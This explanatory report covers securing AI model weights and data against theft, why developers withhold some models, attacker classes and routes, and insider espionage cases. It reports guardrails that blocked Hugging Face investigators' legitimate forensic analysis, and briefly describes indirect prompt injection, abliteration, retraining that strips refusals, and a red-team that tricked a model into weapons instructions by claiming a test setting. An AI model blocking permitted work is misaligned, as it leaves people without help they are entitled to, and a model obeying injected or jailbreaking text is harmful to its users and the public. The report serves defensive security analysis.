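# Securing AI systems against cyberattack, including models kept from wide release

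## What there is to protect in an AI system

Securing an AI system against cyberattack means keeping intruders from stealing, altering or disabling the model, the data behind it and the computers that run it. A decade ago, researchers in "AI security" mostly studied how to fool a narrow program, for instance by doctoring an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, trace the field's present form to large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and coding tools, from GPT-3 in 2020 onwards. A company may now use the same model to write software, serve customers and analyse data, so one break-in can do damage in many places, and the models themselves have become worth stealing.

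Much of the defence is ordinary computer security, but the asset is unusual because it is a set of files that cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. RAND, an American research organisation, observed in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that some models may also need protection because their abilities pose a risk to public safety. Withholding such a model from wide release achieves little if somebody copies it off the developer's server.

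### From the training cluster to the user

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. To set the weights, the developer runs examples through the network, measures the errors and lets an algorithm adjust the weights a little each time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into stages. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for use, and at this stage developers train it to refuse harmful requests.

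*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones: computing, storage, access and management. During training, the storage zone holds the training data, which is expensive to collect and clean and may include personal information. An attacker may want to read this data or secretly add to it. The computing zone runs the developer's code, which contains algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make one laboratory's models better or cheaper than another's. An attacker may also want control of the chips, to run other jobs at the developer's expense or to stop the developer's own.

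Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures that occur daily, sometimes hourly, in training at this scale, and one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Developers therefore save the state of the model frequently, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A long run can leave a series of checkpoints in storage, and the later ones are nearly as capable as the finished model, so a developer who guards only the final version leaves them exposed.

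When training ends, the developer loads the final checkpoint onto servers that answer users' requests. Running a trained model this way is called inference. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics chips, contrasts this with training, which tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters whose configuration the operator controls tightly. Inference is spread across rented chips, shared data centres and several regions, and the same checkpoint stays there unchanged through millions of requests. The weights are therefore exposed in more places, for longer, and often on machines the developer doesn't own.

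Requests reach these servers through a gateway in the access zone, which directs traffic, limits each customer's usage, filters content and often keeps logs. The logs hold users' prompts and the system's answers, including contracts and medical questions, so user data becomes a target at this stage. Some systems also retrieve company documents or query live databases while composing an answer, and an attacker who breaks into such a system may be able to reach those too.

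Administrators run all of this from the management zone, and their tools attract attackers because the tools have such broad access. One example is the baseboard management controller, a small processor on a server's main board that works independently of the operating system. Staff use it to restart the server, change its start-up settings or replace its low-level software.

An attacker may target these assets from outside, perhaps using a zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to the people who could fix it. An insider, such as an employee, a contractor or a partner's technician, has legitimate access and misuses it, willingly or under coercion. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as possible insiders, because these models carry out tasks on their own with access to files and tools. After gaining access, a thief must still move the data out without authorisation, a step known as exfiltration.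 *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes the case of most concern here, in which an attacker compromises the data centre that hosts a model and smuggles the weights out over the network.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harm to any computer system by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody has altered it without authorisation, and availability means that authorised users can reach it when they need it.

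Confidentiality, integrity and availability all apply to AI. If two customers rent the same chip in turn and the operator does not clear its memory properly in between, the second may be able to read remnants of the first one's data, a breach of confidentiality. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research on attacks that compromise integrity by disturbing the memory of graphics chips, which alters the model held there and makes it much less accurate. Availability suffers when somebody floods a model with requests designed to use as much computation as possible, or attacks the building's power and cooling.

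Theft of weights is easy to miss because it damages only confidentiality. The thief takes a copy, the original stays intact and the service keeps running. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced groups, such as state hackers, go undiscovered for years.

### Attack and misuse

NIST (2025) adds a category called misuse to its classification of attacks on machine learning, specifically for generative AI. Vassilev, in a presentation of the scheme, defines misuse as deliberately bypassing the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. For example, a user might word a question so that a chatbot explains something it should refuse to explain. The harm can be serious, but the user has worked through the normal interface and the model stays where it was. The developer may have a record of the conversation, and can close the account or tighten a filter. If someone breaks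 in and copies the weights, the developer can't monitor or restrict how that copy is used.

Some techniques are hard to place on either side of this border. In distillation, someone asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, which transfers some of the first model's abilities without any break-in. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read on another person's behalf, and can use them to reach that person's data. NIST classifies indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy (its nearest equivalent to confidentiality).

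### Why weights get the most attention

Building a leading model takes computing power, data and technique, and the weights are the product of all three. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Gekker and colleagues write that billions of dollars in research and development went into today's weights.

Someone who steals a model's finished weights needs only its architecture and the hardware to run it, according to RAND. The architecture is the plan of the model's layers and connections, which a thief might infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model below half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which a model handles text. At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich,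 Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that stolen weights give their holder a working model at once, whereas a stolen training technique is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to build with it.

The thief also runs that model without the developer's content filters, logs or monitoring, which are part of the system built around the model and are not stored in its weights. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and links to other software.

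Training builds refusals into a model's weights, so they are copied with the file, but a determined person who has the weights can soon remove them. Bengio and colleagues describe how people retrain open-weight models, which anyone can download, on harmful examples to undo their safety training. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks. Developers have tried to build models that resist such retraining. OpenAI reported that deliberately retrained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models did not reach its thresholds for high capability. Other research suggests that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective against retraining than defences added afterwards. But filtering keeps the model from learning an ability, so it helps little when the developer wants to keep that ability for a few trusted users.

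A developer cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them. A victim of password theft can change the password, and a software maker can fix a fault, but a copied model keeps working. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take down a public model, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can keep it and post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot force later corrections onto those copies. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

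Part of the loss from a stolen model fades as other models catch up. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer and its chosen hosts. If that gap holds, a stolen model may be exceptional for only about a year. But if the model has a dangerous ability, the thief would have it during the year that everyone else would have used to prepare.

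### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

The size of a weight file follows from a simple product:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

The second factor depends on the number format. The 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 take two bytes per parameter, and the 8-bit format FP8 takes one. Guo and Tomlinson describe a shift towards these shorter formats, which speed up training and reduce memory traffic and electricity use. Going from 16 bits to 8 also halves the size of the file a thief has to move.

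| Parameters | At 2 bytes each (FP16, BF16) | At 1 byte each (FP8) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 70 gigabytes |
| 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | 1 terabyte |
| 5 trillion | 10 terabytes | 5 terabytes |

Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, so outsiders have to estimate the size of the weights. RAND relied on an outside estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). A reasonable working figure is 2 terabytes, which is one trillion parameters at two bytes each. A checkpoint from the middle of training is usually larger because it also stores the numbers the training algorithm needs to resume.

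The size of a model's weights helps the defender. Two terabytes is roughly a billion pages of plain text, which no engineer can memorise or pass on in conversation. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report by Grunewald and Brass Gershovich of IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible" for this reason. Ideas lack this protection, and participants in a workshop held by Brass Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the most important techniques could leak through an overheard phone call or a casual conversation at a party. RAND makes a similar point about a model's architecture, which is a small amount of information that many researchers and engineers need to know. Training data is also hard to guard, because developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from brokers and so never had sole control of it.

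Few people need to read a model's weight file, even if they use the model all day. RAND therefore favours interfaces that let staff work with a model but make its weights hard to copy, so the developer can keep the file on a few guarded machines.

The large size of a model's weights may do little to prevent theft, because a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and AI data centres have fast links for moving very large datasets in and out. The number of machines to guard also grows with the number of customers, because every cluster that answers requests needs the weights in its memory. A developer that serves a handful of approved users can keep few copies, which is much harder for one that serves hundreds of millions of people across rented data centres.

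## Why some models are kept from wide release

Once a model is finished, its developer must decide separately who may use it and who may hold its weights. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can reach to models published with their training data and code. A reader needs to know only four arrangements to follow the arguments about security.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Example |
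|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone who downloads them | Kimi K3 |
| Closed, sold to all | Any customer | The developer and its chosen hosts | Claude Fable 5 |
| Limited to approved users | Organisations the developer has vetted | The developer and its chosen hosts | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Internal only | The developer's own staff | The developer and its chosen hosts | "Model 2" |

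Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and the other three come from Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. The three closed arrangements differ in how many people may send requests to the model. Having fewer users makes misuse less likely, but doesn't by itself stop someone who breaks into a server.

### Three models and the reasons their developers gave

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and such abilities might soon reach people with no commitment to using them safely. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations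 that build or maintain important software. The aim was to let them find and repair flaws in their own systems first.

Anthropic has since widened access in steps. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it announced Claude Fable 5, a public model that shares its weights with the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but blocks cyber work that could help attackers. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access that security teams can apply for. The later Mythos 5.2 is still only for vetted organisations because its skills in cybersecurity and biology could help someone mount cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

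OpenAI restricted only some features of a model. On 1 September 2026 it said that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra but would keep the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated "Critical" on its own scale for cyber ability, the news site Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A spokesperson said the company wanted to help businesses prevent attacks without empowering attackers, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to offer the features to more defenders later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune added that OpenAI regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, so offering restricted access serves a commercial purpose as well as a safety one.

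Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in a risk report in August 2026 and said it had no plans to release the model. Staff use it heavily for coding, generating data and tasks that it carries out on its own. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company explained that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to release, and that Model 2 is one of them.

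The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guessed at other reasons: Model 2 might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. The test results he quoted are uneven. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which he equated with about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Going by Anthropic's stated reason, Model 2 is unreleased rather than restricted, since nobody has said that wide access would be dangerous, though it would still be worth stealing.

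### The case for holding a model back

When a developer does withhold a model as dangerous, its case depends on five claims:

1. The model has an ability that could cause severe harm in many hands.
2. Its safeguards stop working once other people hold the weights.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. Other developers will take long enough to catch up for the delay to be useful.
5. Withholding the model costs less than the harm it prevents.

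The evidence that such models could cause severe harm comes largely from Anthropic's own tests. Using Mythos Preview, the company found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

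Maintainers have fixed all three. Anthropic published technical details of some of the fixed flaws, so outsiders can check part of its claim. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and promised the details once they were fixed.

Finding flaws like these used to take rare expertise, which limited the number of attackers. The security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, agrees that AI currently favours attackers in cybersecurity. But he also thinks existing models are already useful to them, including open models that anyone can run without restrictions. This matters because the harm to weigh is the marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate, so a series of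 releases can be dangerous even if each one looks acceptable compared with the last.

There is better evidence that safeguards fail once a model's weights are released. Besides retraining a model on harmful examples, people now use a technique called abliteration, which alters the model so that it stops refusing requests. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard helps organisations defend their AI systems, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. The same article, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, reported that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the word "abliterated".

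Mindgard also spent a week manipulating Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, until it produced instructions for making bombs and nerve agents. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers interfered with the model's instructions and convinced it that it was in a test environment, and people trick closed models in similar ways. Rescorla calls the guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective" and describes an arms race between the people who build them and the people who bypass them.

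Keeping the weights closed therefore isn't enough to justify selling access to everybody. In early June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to put a model like Mythos Preview on general sale. Such safeguards are hard to build because defenders and attackers ask for much the same things. A filter strict enough to stop an attacker will also block some honest security work, a tradeoff accepted for Fable 5.

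Hardly anyone disputes that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Access to a closed model can end at any time. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a while, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls on the model. A developer that holds a model back can still release it later, which is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, but not to wait indefinitely.

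### How long the head start lasts

Withholding a model would achieve little if an equivalent appeared a week later. Researchers usually estimate the head start by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the test scores of the best closed ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported a gap of up to a year, but that figure came from 2025 data and now looks too long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates four to seven months on cyber tasks, which are more relevant here.

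Rescorla gives a longer historical lag, six months to a year, for the best Chinese models, which are also the best open-weight models. He says that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.2, are now competitive with the leaders on certain tasks by some measurements. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, says its model trails the top American models overall but claims that it beats Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

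If the institute's estimate applied to Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement in April, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic's forecast was slightly later. In June, it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. In a cybersecurity plan published in April, OpenAI also thought such abilities were unlikely to stay with a few American laboratories for long.

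None of these figures fits a restricted model exactly. They summarise performance across many tests, and the gap for one dangerous ability could be shorter or longer. Competitors also learn by studying and using each other's products, which they can't do with a restricted model, so they may need more time to match it.

Supporters of withholding models argue that a delay of a few months is valuable because developers can repair software in that time. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic described the restriction as giving defenders "a window of time". Willison (2026), an independent software developer, reached a similar view in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

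By early June, the initial group of roughly 50 partners in Anthropic's project had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that the slowest work was now checking the flaws, telling the people responsible and writing repairs. Each repair protects only the machines on which somebody installs it. When Anthropic launched the project, it warned that defending the world's digital infrastructure might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months.

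The programme was also small relative to the need. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 organisations. It chose them carefully. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so one repair to their software may protect many users. Four to seven months is probably enough time to fix many of the worst flaws in the most widely shared software, but it is too short for the many hospitals, schools and small firms running older systems.

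The reply also applies only to software. Defences against a biological weapon include stockpiles of medicines and the screening of DNA orders, which nobody can distribute as a software update. A few months' delay gives much less protection against such weapons, and a developer that withholds a model because of its skill in biology would need a longer head start than the measured lag suggests.

### What withholding costs

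On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter supporting open-weight models. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, according to Lichtenberg (2026). The number soon passed 70 and exceeded 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's hosted copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed, although they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not, as Axios noted in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

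The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of its weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they asked the US government not to respond by prohibiting open weights. A company can support that position and still hold back a particular model. OpenAI signed in July and restricted Astra's cyber features about five weeks later. Losing the benefits that the signatories claim for openness is still a disadvantage of withholding a model.

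The signatories argue that one of these benefits is defence, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. In July, for example, Hugging Face investigators tried to use Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the code from a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but the models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reported. The investigators used open-weight models instead.

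Anthropic offers vetted access, which reduces blocking for security teams it has approved. This could have helped Hugging Face, but only if the company had applied beforehand, since an organisation under attack can't wait for approval.

For defenders without direct access to Mythos 5, Anthropic has begun to offer tools that run the model in the background. A customer of its Claude Security product selects some of its own code for Mythos 5 to scan and receives a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never writes a prompt for Mythos 5, so can't ask it to turn one of those flaws into an attack. Anthropic reasons that the danger is greatest when users can steer a model directly. The design could bring much of the model's benefit to thousands of organisations that would never pass individual vetting. It suits routine scanning better than investigations, where people don't know at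 the start what they will need to ask.

Vetted users also give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to share its data with anyone.

The signatories also argue that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many independent researchers can examine an open one and improve its safeguards. They rely mainly on an analogy with open-source software, where public code has often proved more secure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed a few days later. He thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The analogy is also imperfect, because the maintainer of an open-source program can publish a corrected version that most users will want, but someone who has removed a model's safeguards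 will not want them restored.

Models used only internally receive the least outside scrutiny. Approved users of Mythos Preview could try it themselves and compare their findings. The public knows about Model 2 only through Anthropic, which admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the risk report, but thezvi noted that it had not done so.

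Vetted access does not answer the remaining objection, that withholding models concentrates power. Axios argued in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm they turn down may have to compete with one they approved. The signatories add that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind, so that the companies would no longer make some of these choices.

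The harm from withholding a model depends on how much a developer withholds and for how long. Most people lose little if it withholds one set of abilities for some months, sells a version with safeguards, and steadily gives more defenders access. A company that kept its best models to itself for years would do much more harm, and the benefit would shrink as competitors built similar models. The argument for withholding is therefore a good one for narrow, temporary restrictions on models with a demonstrated dangerous ability, but a poor one for secrecy as a general policy.

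### What the head start depends on

Even a narrow restriction works only while the developer keeps the model's weights secure. A thief who copies them doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. In one respect, theft is worse than an open release, which gives defenders the model at the same time as attackers. After a theft, the thief and anyone he shares it with have the model while most defenders are still waiting for access.

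Limiting a model to a few approved users doesn't necessarily limit the number of places that must be guarded. Anthropic gave participants in Project Glasswing access to Mythos Preview through its own service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If someone had copied the weights from any server behind these services in the first week, the partners would have had days instead of months to repair their software, and they might not have known it.

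## Who attacks AI developers, and by what routes

People who might try to copy a model range from teenagers to intelligence agencies, and a defence that stops a teenager may not slow an agency down. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore divides attacks into five "operational capacities", numbered OC1 to OC5 from least to most capable. Each class describes a single operation, so the same country can appear in more than one. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a few top priorities.

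| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable hacker | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
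| OC4: standard state operations | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND puts insiders in the same category as crime syndicates, OC3, because guarding against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. An insider may have little money or hacking skill but already has access that a syndicate would spend months trying to get.

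The budgets cover only the operation itself, not what the attacker built beforehand. A zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so even the cheapest could use up an OC2 attacker's budget. A state that already has a stock of zero-days can reuse one at almost no extra cost, although each use risks exposing it. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's safety by what it would cost to break in from scratch.

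### Nine kinds of route

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes to a model's weights, in nine categories. RAND included a route if it found a real attack that used the route, if most experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

Four categories, containing 15 routes in total, cover hacking in the usual sense. The most familiar is running unauthorised code, in which an attacker exploits a software flaw to run commands on a machine. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier.

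In the second category, attackers steal passwords and other credentials or trick people into revealing them. Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung this way. Other attackers undermine the access control system, which determines who may see what. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a company that certified the identity of websites, produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.

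An attacker can also bypass the main defences by finding an unprotected copy or entry point. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, equal in size to nineteen 2-terabyte models, because an access token (a kind of digital key) gave wider access than intended. Forgotten checkpoints are a similar danger, since a security team can't protect files it doesn't know about.

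A fifth category applies only to AI. Machine-learning software changes quickly and relies on a lot of outside code that nobody has checked thoroughly. Attackers once put a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, and took data from the machines that installed it. The category also includes distillation and model extraction, in which someone tries to work out a model's weights from its answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. It is much less clear whether anyone could extract a whole model, and the experts' opinions ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

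The remaining categories involve more than hacking:

- **Hard-to-reach data and networks.** Some attackers reach computers that have no connection to the internet. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that did so through USB devices over 15 years, and suspected state involvement in all of them.
- **Physical access.** Thieves broke into a data facility in Chicago, incapacitated the guard and took server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years.
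- **Supply chains.** An attack through the software supplier SolarWinds reached Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon.
- **Human intelligence.** Attackers bribe, blackmail or plant people. The planners of Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant.

The categories overlap; RAND, for example, lists the front companies under supply chains. Real operations also usually combine several routes. The attacker who got into the LastPass employee's computer recorded a password typed there and used it to reach the company's systems. A developer with excellent software security can therefore still have a model stolen through a cleaner or a supplier.

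### Which attackers can use which routes

RAND and its experts scored every route for every class of attacker from 1 to 5. A 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance above 80%. The imagined target is an average technology company with only widely available security. An attempt counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

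| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Planting a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Amateurs score no higher than 3 on any of the 38 routes. OC2 attackers score 4 or 5 on two routes, OC3 attackers on 13, OC4 on 18 and OC5 on 29. So a company that has defended itself only against amateurs and lone hackers is still far from safe against organised criminals or its own staff, let alone states. On nine routes, only states score above 1, although RAND counts eight in its text. These include armed break-ins and planted job candidates, which many companies may never have thought about.

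RAND based the scores on judgement, drawing on interviews with 32 people, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops with experts. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a true average. If experts called an attack impossible but there was evidence that someone had carried it out, RAND overruled them.

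Agreement was strongest on ordinary hacking and less capable attackers, and much lower on spying, physical attacks and what states can do. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers who matter most to the holder of a restricted model. The scores may also be too high for a developer whose security is well above average.

A score of 1 can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. RAND treats a route with that score as infeasible when deciding which defences are needed against a given class of attacker. But many amateurs are willing to try, and if each attempt had a 20% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

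In their later study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the exercise and found 44 routes. One of the additions is shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen as they work. Their experts ranked human intelligence as the top threat, and thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees and exposed passwords.

### What has happened to AI developers

Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but models have leaked. RAND cites reports of a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

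The best-documented case since then was at OpenAI. On 30 September 2026, employees found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room where staff often discussed research and product plans. It had been there for about two days, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. They say security staff found a similar device in his bag.

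The allegations remain unproved. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) noted that the criminal complaint doesn't explain what the recordings were for. The complaint also doesn't establish that the Saudi government took part, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Alfozan's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. According to a court filing described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

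OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, this was an OC3 attack by an insider aimed at ideas, since a microphone can't pick up weights. The filing also says he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A tool that can search a whole company may show employees things they would not otherwise see, a kind of risk Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned about.

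In an earlier case, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. They alleged that he began uploading hundreds of confidential files to a personal account in 2022 while secretly working with two companies in China, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. The files concerned the data centres where Google trains and runs large models. BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With AI Tech Theft for Chinese Firms* (2024) noted that prosecutors did not allege at that stage that he had passed specific stolen data to either company.

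Ding's alleged method was simple. Prosecutors say a colleague scanned his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work while he was in China. Google did not learn that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up until three days after he resigned, well over a year after the uploads began. A large company with an experienced security team had missed an employee copying files for a long time, which suggests that a patient insider is more dangerous than one person's modest resources would imply.

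Anthropic disclosed in a filing before its stock-market listing in November 2026 that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). The company also warned that states and competitors could pressure its employees. RAND thought that only states had a reasonable chance of getting a planted candidate hired. The filing is consistent with that, because applying is much easier than getting hired.

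Some people suspect more spying than these cases show. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI companies, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. The security consultant Randy Watt told Mint that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". Neither offered evidence of a particular spy, so their claims are opinions and shouldn't count as incidents. Five unnamed people told reporters that OpenAI's controls had been lax for years and that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. That would make theft easier, but it isn't evidence that any has occurred.

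### Watching the staff

Companies have responded by scrutinising their staff more closely. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and uses turnstiles and tented areas to close off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to watch for risks among its staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Much of this comes from one person familiar with each company's plans, though Anthropic confirmed that it vets staff strictly and monitors insider risk.

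OpenAI also trains employees to recognise approaches by spies. In one scenario, a friendly parent at a playground keeps asking about work and turns out to be a spy, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. Trainers have warned of offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and attempts at seduction. The training is cheap and addresses social engineering, the route with the highest scores in RAND's table, but it does nothing about an employee who has already decided to steal.

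Vetting can also go wrong by treating nationality as a stand-in for disloyalty. The leading American developers employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. A policy based on nationality would drive away many honest researchers and still miss a resentful or blackmailed American. When Google and OpenAI began screening staff more tightly in 2024, there were already concerns about rising xenophobia in technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Limiting what each employee can access avoids this problem because the limits apply to everyone.

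### Why silence is weak evidence

No theft of a model has been confirmed, but some may have occurred. The theft of weights is easy to miss, and a company that discovers one may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Many of RAND's national security experts also said that the public had never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about.

How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that somebody has stolen a certain model, and that one theft in five would be public by now. Hearing nothing should then lower the estimate only to about 26%:

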